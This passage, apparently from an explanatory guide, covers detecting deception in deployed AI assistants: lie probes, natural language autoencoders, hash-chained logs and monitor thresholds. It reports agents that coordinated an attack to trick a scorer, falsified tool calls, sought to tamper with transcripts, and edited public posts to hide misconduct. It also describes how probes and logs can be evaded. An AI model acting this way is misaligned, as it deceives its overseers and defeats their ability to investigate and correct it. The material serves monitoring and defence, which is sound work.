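| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

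A score of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, because the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The last column shows that the activations did differ between lies and honest answers. For that column, the researchers asked the model whether it had been deceptive, fitted a probe to half of the test and scored it on the other half. Such a probe can use any peculiarity of the test, so these figures are optimistic upper limits.

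No single layer or kind of training lie was best, either. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the highest score. Faulty tests may explain some of the failures, since Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled examples in the ones about hazardous knowledge.

Cooney and colleagues also tried probes on models that had learned to lie through training. They built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine endings when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on these models. The accuracy of another probe, which read the activations after the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

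On prompted lies, by contrast, detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models the researchers tested. They conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one tool in an audit.

### What a probe may learn instead

A probe can fail to transfer because it has learned something that merely accompanied the lies in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by separating truth from features that usually accompany it. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared the right answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned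 to treat a broken instruction as a sign of dishonesty. The exception generally had its scores reversed on other tests.

This error would be serious for the heater company, whose assistant is instructed to keep refunds low. The assistant would be following that instruction if it gave a false denial but might be breaking it if it made an honest admission, so a probe that detects disobedience could flag the honest answer and miss the lie.

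Role play caused similar trouble. The researchers told models to act as characters such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe that used the "did you lie?" question had an AUROC of 0.90 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant, but this fell to 0.33 when the true and false answers followed the same character description.

von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the system's instructions demanded a false answer, so that obedience no longer went with truth. The new probe scored 0.976 on the role-play comparison. It also scored perfectly on all three tests of misleading cues, which is less impressive because the researchers had designed its training data with those cues in mind. On another model, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the same three tests but still scored only 0.17 on role play, so other misleading cues probably remain undiscovered.

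The heater company can build matched examples from its files. The reply "no known fault" is true for a sound batch and false for the faulty one, so two conversations can have the same question and reply and differ only in the quality report. The company should include honest answers that break the refund instruction and angry customers who accuse a shop of lying. It should also leave some kinds of lie out of the training data and use them to test the probe.

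### What more data and a follow-up question can do

Models rarely deceive spontaneously, and nobody has a collection of confirmed lies by highly capable models with harmful goals. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, is the newest and largest attempt to work around this shortage of real examples. Its dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, balanced between honest answers and knowing falsehoods. To avoid disputes about what a model believed, the researchers mostly used false statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation.

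About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset includes honest and dishonest replies to this question after both honest and dishonest first answers, so a probe can't do well just by recognising that the conversation contains a lie somewhere.

The same question helps when the probe is in use. After the assistant answers, the monitor inserts a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fills in "Yes" and records the probe's score. It then fills in "No" instead and subtracts the second score from the first. If the original answer was a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and should score higher than "No". For example, if talk about dangerous heaters raises every score, a deceptive conversation might score 1.4 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", while an honest one might score 1.1 and 1.3. The "Yes" scores are similar, but the differences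 are 1.2 and −0.2.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than the monitor did. The probes kept improving as the researchers added training data, up to the full dataset, but they performed much worse on the smallest models.

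These results are much better than the Apollo probe's, but the comparison favours the probes. The language-model monitors did not see the agents' reasoning, and the researchers set each detector's threshold using the test data. Most of the training conversations were also artificial. The researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. In *AgentDecept*, a linear probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of them when the threshold was set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The heater company should therefore ask for recall at a false positive rate it can tolerate.

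#### When the transcript can't settle the question

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text. They asked two models whether they had a particular secret goal, and both denied it in the same way, but only one was lying. Across eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, just above 0.80 for two and 0.63 for the last.

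A simpler method did about as well. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying that it had lied, without reading its activations. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. This method is a good first choice for a buyer whose supplier reveals token probabilities but not activations.

Tests on the eighth model organism showed a limit that more data may not remove. The researchers had trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false positive rate when the model denied this goal to a business customer, but only 2% when it gave the same denial to a free customer. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona in some sense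 doesn't believe it has the goal. Similarly, if the heater assistant's misleading behaviour belongs to the persona it adopts with customers, the probe could miss its false denials to an auditor who questions it in a neutral test.

The FIBS probes are also not designed to detect statements that are true but misleading, such as the assistant's reply about factory safety checks. FAR.AI's earlier essay, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, suggests that the monitor could ask the model whether it had answered as the user would expect if they had full information, and fill in "yes" as the model's reply. If the model had misled the user by omission, that "yes" would be a false statement that a probe might recognise.

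### What the system must provide

A probe needs access to the model's activations while the model is running. The FIBS probes use six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, so access to the final layer alone would not be enough. If the monitor uses follow-up questions, it also needs to be able to insert a question and fill in the answer in a separate copy of the conversation, so that neither the customer nor the assistant sees them later.

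Saving these activations takes a lot of space. Even Gemma3-1B, a very small model, has 1,152 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, six layers of a 2,000-token conversation take up about 28 megabytes, compared with roughly 8 kilobytes for the text. Scoring each token as the model produces it avoids this, because the company can keep the scores and discard the activations. But the company then can't apply a better probe to those activations later. A good compromise is to keep the exact text and the exact version of the model, so that engineers can recompute the activations by running the conversation through the model again.

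Scoring activations as the model runs takes little extra computation because the model produces them anyway. Kramár and colleagues found that their preferred probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team's tests suggest that probes should pass uncertain cases to a language model. Google has since deployed probes of this kind against cyber misuse in Gemini.

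The company must check and re-fit the probe whenever the model changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites experiments in which further reinforcement learning reduced probes' average AUROC to 0.376 on subjects they had not been trained on, although nobody had trained the models against the probes. Its own experiments indicate that the information was still present. At the final layer, probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts separated truth from falsehood perfectly, while probes fitted only to compliant contexts scored near zero. To re-fit the probe, the company therefore has to run both honest conversations and its staged lies through every new version of the model.

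To find out whether a probe has learned the wrong thing, auditors need more than its scores. They must be able to run their own matched examples, choose other layers and fit their own probes on the version of the model that customers use. A supplier could allow this on its own machines without handing over the model.

If the heater company buys a closed model, it may not get access to the model's activations. It could instead run each transcript through an open-weight model and probe that model's activations. *AgentDecept* got its results this way, by replaying conversations from Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash. This method can reveal a contradiction between the quality report and the answer, because both are in the transcript, but not a secret that exists only inside the original model.

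### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance, while a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without anyone specifying what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers use this indirect test because they don't know what an activation encodes and so can't grade the description itself.

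The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that survives the trip through words:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and the double bars denote distance. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

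This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled descriptions even as the reconstructions improved.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The heater company would need to make the same distinction to decide whether a false denial was planned.

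*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a model that answers a specific question about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could raise or lower the oracle's test scores by ten percentage points. The question can also suggest the answer. For example, asking an oracle whether the heater assistant is hiding a defect may be enough to make "yes" a plausible answer.

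#### How to check the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Researchers can easily check this kind of claim against the text, but they have to use indirect tests for claims about what the model was thinking, because there is no text to check those against.

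Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. A theme such as "hiding the defect" would therefore be worth investigating if it appeared at eight tokens in a row, but a single mention would be weak evidence.

Researchers can also test a description of a model's activations by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned this plan. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. A success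 is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but a failure is little evidence against the description, because the plan may also exist at other layers or tokens.

Evidence from outside the activations, such as training data, can also confirm a description. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. Anthropic's researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with untranslated answers.

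Another check is to change the situation in a way that should change the description. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets. The heater company could change the quality report so that the batch has no fault and see whether the descriptions stop mentioning concealment.

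In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which the model, Qwen3-8B, invented a result without saying so. Some of the method's descriptions revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records", but the results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method. The researchers reduced false claims in the descriptions by having a judge reward accurate claims near the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they used the judge throughout.

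Every test score improved early in training, but some later fell even as the reconstructions kept getting better. The descriptions showed no lasting improvement at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. So a description might show that the refund target was present in the assistant's computation, but the company would still need to rerun the conversation without it to learn whether the target changed the answer.

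The method is also too slow for routine monitoring. It generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, and Anthropic's researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The heater company could still use it on the few tokens around a denial that another monitor has flagged.

### Training against a probe

If a developer uses a lie probe's score as a training reward, the model may learn to hide its lies from the probe instead of learning not to lie. Grading the chain of thought carries the same risk, but lies hidden from a probe are harder to notice because people can't read activations for themselves.

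FAR.AI's team thinks that probes will withstand ordinary reinforcement learning better than monitors that read text. A model depends on its internal representations, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and ordinary training rewards the model for what it writes, not for its activations. The team reports that models in its own experiments adapted surprisingly little against probes. However, this argument is about training in which the probe's score plays little or no part. The team would like to use lie detectors to train models one day, but says the research doesn't yet support doing so.

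For now, the heater company should keep the probe's score out of the reward. It should also avoid selecting the version of the assistant with the lowest score, because repeated selection favours versions the probe misses. A second probe, fitted to different examples and never shown to the people who train the assistant, would help reveal the damage if someone breaks either rule.

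## Keeping records the system cannot alter

Almost every check described so far relies on stored records. A monitor can tell that the assistant's "no" contradicts the quality report only if it has a record of which report the assistant opened. Something other than the assistant has to create these records, because otherwise the monitor would only be comparing one account from the assistant with another.

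Suppose the heater company gives the assistant a logging tool and tells it to note every file it opens. An assistant that tells a customer there is no known fault could also write "batch checked, nothing found" in the log, and the monitor would find no contradiction. The company can avoid this by having the software that connects the assistant to the files record each file it opens, regardless of what the assistant says about it.

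The chain of thought is harder to protect because the model itself writes it. Outside software can save the text as the model produces it and block later changes. The stored copy shows what the model wrote, but the reasoning may still be false or incomplete.

### The flight recorder proposal

An early proposal for such a recorder came from robotics. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state. They argued that investigators would need these data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody could establish responsibility without them. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots that lacked this transparency.

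In Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box” That Explains Their Decision-Making*, Winfield says that if an accident investigator finds no internal log, "it'll be more or less impossible to tell what happened". In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he describes the ethical black box as a data logger and says that both robots and AIs should have one. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had built and tested several recorders, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, and had drafted a standard for others to use.

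A language model agent's recorder needs to log the text that reaches the agent and the agent's commands and messages, in place of sensor data and movements. It also needs better protection than a flight recorder, because an agent with access to a computer, unlike an aircraft, may have both the means and a reason to edit the record.

### What the record should contain

*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, recommends that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. The report is based partly on interviews with 25 experts. In a summary of it, Taylor lists logging and incident response among the neglected areas of oversight research.

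To reproduce a conversation, the heater company needs the model and all its inputs. To investigate the conversation, the company also needs to know what the assistant did and what resulted. The table shows the entry the recorder might write when the assistant opens the quality report.

| Field | Example entry | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Entry 2 of conversation 9051, 14:02:07 UTC | The order of events |
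| Instance | Support assistant, copy 31 | Which of many identical copies acted |
| Model version | Version 4.1, with a fingerprint of its files | The ability to rerun the conversation |
| Instructions | Instruction file 12, which includes the refund target | A possible motive |
| Messages from other agents | None | Requests that the assistant may have treated as instructions |
| Reasoning | "Customer has batch 417. Check the quality report." | Evidence of a misreading or a plan |
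| Tool call as requested | Open the quality report for batch 417 | What the assistant tried to do |
| Tool call as executed | File server opened report 417, third revision | Whether the event matched the request |
| Tool result | "Thermostat fault. Units may overheat." | What the assistant had been told |
| Previous hash and own hash | 164 and 723 | Evidence that someone altered the log |

The tool call takes up two rows because what the assistant requests can differ from what happens. The assistant may ask for the latest report and receive an old revision, in which case a false denial would be an honest mistake. The file server should therefore record what it opened. If the company instead logged the assistant's request and assumed the server had carried it out, it would blame the assistant for the server's error.

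An instance is one running copy of a model. If all instances share a name, the log can't show whether two hundred false denials came from one instance or from all of them. Knowing this could help find the cause, since one instance might have read a misleading note that the others didn't.

A version number is enough only if the model stays the same between updates. Taylor warns that future systems may store memories in formats that people can't easily interpret, or keep adjusting their weights (the numbers learned in training) between conversations. The company would then have to save the memory or the weights as they were when the assistant answered. Messages between agents also need to be in text so that investigators can read them.

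### How a hash chain exposes alterations

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of limited length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and a changed text almost always produces a different one. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the new entry, and h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash. Changing an entry therefore changes its hash and every hash after it.

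A toy hash function can be worked by hand. It converts each letter in the entry to its position in the alphabet (a is 1, z is 26) and adds up these numbers. It then adds three times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits of the total. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as zero. The right-hand column shows the result of inserting "no" into the second entry.

| Entry | Sum of letters | Original hash | Hash after the change |
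|---|---|---|---|
| 1. customer asks | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| 2. report lists fault | 231, or 260 with "no" | 3 × 164 + 231 = 723 | 3 × 164 + 260 = 752 |
| 3. reply no fault | 165 | 3 × 723 + 165 = 2,334, so 334 | 3 × 752 + 165 = 2,421, so 421 |

If the intruder changes only the text of the second entry, anyone who recalculates its hash gets 752, while the log still contains 723. If the intruder also replaces 723 with 752, the second entry passes the check but the third fails, because its hash should now be 421 and the log contains 334. If the intruder recalculates and replaces every later hash as well, the false log passes every check.

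So the chain is useful only if the company keeps a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. If a separate machine holds the number 334, a log that ends in 421 can't be the original. The saved number also makes it possible to detect that someone has cut the last entry. Because one number is enough to check everything before it, the company can easily send a copy of that number to an outside party. If the recorder sends its latest hash once a minute, an intruder who takes over the log can rewrite at most about a minute of it unnoticed.

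With the toy function, it is easy to change an entry without changing its hash, for example by rearranging the letters. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces numbers of up to 78 digits. Its designers intended to make it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

Deleting a customer's words for privacy would break a hash chain that covers them directly. The recorder can instead store each text outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain, so that staff can delete the text without breaking the chain. The hash should also cover a random number that staff delete along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it.

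#### What the chain cannot prevent

A hash chain reveals that someone changed an entry, but the company can recover the original wording only from a second copy. The chain also provides no evidence that the original entry was true. If the file server wrongly records that the report lists no fault, the chain will preserve that error, just as it will preserve a lie that the assistant wrote into its own log.

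The chain also omits events that nothing recorded. For example, the assistant might learn of the fault from an e-mail forwarded by a colleague, which reaches it through a connection the recorder doesn't cover. The best protection is a second record from a different system. The company's messaging service keeps its own list of replies sent to customers, so an engineer can compare that list with the assistant's log and investigate any reply that appears in only one of them.

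### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can learn from records that fall short of this standard. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

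Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. At first the investigators weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent, and they mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. A recorder that stamped each message with its sender's identity would have let them do this from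 the first day.

The agents had the same problem. Any of them could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing messages cryptographically, which means attaching a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with the matching public key. METR counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys and 429 signed messages. It also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature, in which case the signature gave it no protection.

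#### What the investigators could establish

The investigators could estimate how complete their evidence was because the message board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The heater company could run the same check on 100 customer replies from its messaging service.

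METR used these records to reconstruct the main sequence of events. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, the attack spread rapidly on 11 July, and most of the agents stopped early the next day. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to determine their motives. Judged by their actions alone, the agents obtained private data from Hugging Face, which looks like an attempt to steal the answers to the test. In their reasoning and messages, however, they mostly discussed how OpenAI would score their work and how they could trick the scorer. METR concluded that tricking the scorer was the main purpose of the attack. The reasoning also indicated that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because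 they expected it to help the group.

The investigators had this evidence partly because the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. OpenAI had built no such check. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer and gave no sign of wanting to fool people. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that this lack of interest may reflect OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on the chain of thought. Agents that expected investigators to read their reasoning might leave a less useful record.

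#### What the unreliable transcripts cost

The agents had falsified tool calls, so a transcript showed one command when a different one had run. METR's automated search found such calls in 96 transcripts but missed others, including those of the agent that started the main board. The transcripts still showed agents preparing to falsify calls, so a monitor could look for that preparation even if it couldn't trust the commands recorded afterwards.

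Some agents also realised that they could edit the logs on their own machines, but correctly concluded that these weren't the main copies. This is good evidence for keeping the main record outside any machine that an agent can change. A falsified tool call shows that the software that reports what a command did should be kept outside such machines too.

Investigators probably spent more time on ordinary gaps in the records than on the falsified calls. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a machine had reset and wiped the latest entries. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

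Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody could tell the investigators why, though METR suspects that an outside process shut them down. A record of every command to start, stop or reset an agent would probably have answered the question quickly, so the recorder should cover the people and programs that manage the agents as well as the agents themselves.

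Some evidence was lost during repairs. When OpenAI replaced the affected software on 6 July, it erased an earlier message board that agents had used in June. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the main board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. A hash-chained log of everything written to that system, with recent hashes stored elsewhere, would have let METR check.

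The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. So they could read what its copies had written, but they couldn't change one detail of an agent's situation to see whether it still joined in. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, but a company can keep a secured copy for supervised tests.

#### Who reads a record this long

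The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts, too many to read themselves. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and checked what they could of the resulting analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

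GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, so METR's investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lie but weren't confident they would have caught one. A company that keeps an independent record should therefore use at least one different model to read it, and have people check the passages the conclusions depend on.

AISI has released software that makes this kind of checking easier. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, note that analysts who use AI assistants have a lot of freedom in how they classify an agent's behaviour, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The software puts the assistant's labels on a timeline and links each to the part of the transcript it describes. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on a test that generated almost 13 million tokens. The heater company should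 store the labels, the name of the model that assigned them and the instructions it received, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

An investigation may also need records from long before the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover this question. To answer it, investigators would need the training data, the graders' scores and saved copies of the model from before and after each stage. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may lose the evidence before the investigation ends.

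### What AISI changed after its own incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents in a cybersecurity test had used their internet access against real people and organisations. AISI had run the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm.

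In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless, which could have misled an investigator who relied on those posts. AISI had transcripts of the runs and reviewed all of them with automated scans and expert reading.

However, AISI discovered the behaviour through general security monitoring, not the transcripts. The monitoring detected the data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. It acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

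AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would add monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task while a test is running, tighten limits on internet access, and review how it designs its tests, including whether agents can actually solve the tasks. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most testing, with further work to come. AISI has also been searching its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, which it can do only where it kept adequate records.

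The heater company can use one recorder for both purposes by sending each entry to the log and to a live monitor at the same time. The recorder should also log the monitor's decisions, so that an investigator can later see what the monitor flagged and what it let through. If the recorder stops working, the assistant should pass safety questions to staff until the recorder works again. Otherwise a crash, including one caused by an agent, would leave customers with answers that nobody can check.

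## Setting alarms that reviewers can handle

Someone has to review the conversations that a live monitor flags. When deception is rare, the reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags honest conversations.

### Why most flags are false when deception is rare

Suppose the supplier of the heater assistant runs similar assistants for many businesses. Together the assistants hold a million conversations a day, and 100 are deceptive. The supplier's monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be a strong result for any detector described so far. It flags 95 of the deceptive conversations, along with 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, about 0.9%, so a reviewer has to read, on average, more than a hundred flagged conversations to find one that is deceptive.

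The general formula is

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that are deceptive. Better recall hardly helps here, because perfect recall would add only five true flags. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest conversation in 10,500. Even confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. If the monitor flags none of 30,000 honest test conversations, the supplier can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

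The same monitor would do very well where misbehaviour is common, as reward hacking can be. A model reward hacks when it finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, found this in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three benchmarks. At a rate of 50%, the supplier's monitor would be right about 99% of the time, so a developer watching such runs has a much easier problem than a company watching customer service.

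A company can also monitor a narrower set of conversations in which deception is more common. Suppose 200 owners of heaters from the faulty batch ask the heater assistant about safety each day, and it misleads 20 of them. The same monitor would correctly flag 19 of those conversations and wrongly flag about two others.

### Adding a second check

If the supplier can't narrow the set, it can run a second check on everything the first one flags. Suppose this check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. For the table, suppose also that a person needs five minutes to review each remaining flag.

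| Checks | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reviewing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Second check makes independent errors | 86 | 100 | 46% | 16 hours |
| Second check repeats 20% of the first check's false alarms | 86 | about 2,000 | 4% | about 174 hours |

If the two checks make independent errors, two people could review the flags. If the second check repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, the supplier needs about 22 reviewers. In both cases, the second check also discards nine or ten true flags, so overall recall falls from 95% to about 86%.

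Two checks that use the same evidence are more likely to raise the same false alarms, just as they are more likely to miss the same lies. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed, which suggests that checks on activations and checks on text can make different errors.

Checks that use different evidence can still make correlated errors, because some honest conversations are hard for every kind of check. In Google DeepMind tests by Kramár and colleagues, the researchers' preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, wrongly flagged 0.3%. On harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, the rates were 11.5% and 19.7%. Even if the two checks' errors were independent within each group, about 2.3% of the cybersecurity conversations would trigger both checks, compared with about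 0.002% of the ordinary prompts.

A probe and a language model may both flag an honest answer as a lie, such as when the heater company tells a customer who has just described a burning smell, "we know of no fault in your batch". The quality report would show that the answer is honest, because it lists no fault for that batch. The most useful second check therefore compares the answer with the stored record.

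### A cheap monitor for everything and a costly one for suspects

Monitoring every conversation with a capable language model can cost about as much as running the assistant. Kramár and colleagues reduced this cost with a cascade that starts with a cheap monitor, a probe. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and passes it to a more expensive language model for classification if the score is in between.

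When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, with errors weighted by importance. The team estimates that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error were wide. Beyond a certain point, passing more cases to the language model made the results worse, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of spending.

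*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that Anthropic, like Google, runs probes first and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Both companies designed these systems to catch misuse by customers. Google's reads only what the user sends, so it could not detect a lie in the reply. A monitor for deception would need to read both sides of the exchange, as Anthropic's does.

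The system most relevant to deception is the one OpenAI uses on its own internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that run before people respond: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The heater company doesn't need as many layers, but it can use the same order, starting with its file comparison because that takes almost no resources.

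A second stage is not always worth having. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model made by the researchers' company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current word. With both set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

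The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on more than a million passages labelled under the company's own policy. But it shows that a language model may be the weaker of two checks. If so, letting the model overrule the probe could discard many true flags.

The 5% limit also allows far too many false flags to review by hand. At that rate, a million honest conversations a day would produce 50,000 false flags, although ordinary conversations should be flagged less often than ones chosen to be difficult.

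### Setting thresholds by severity

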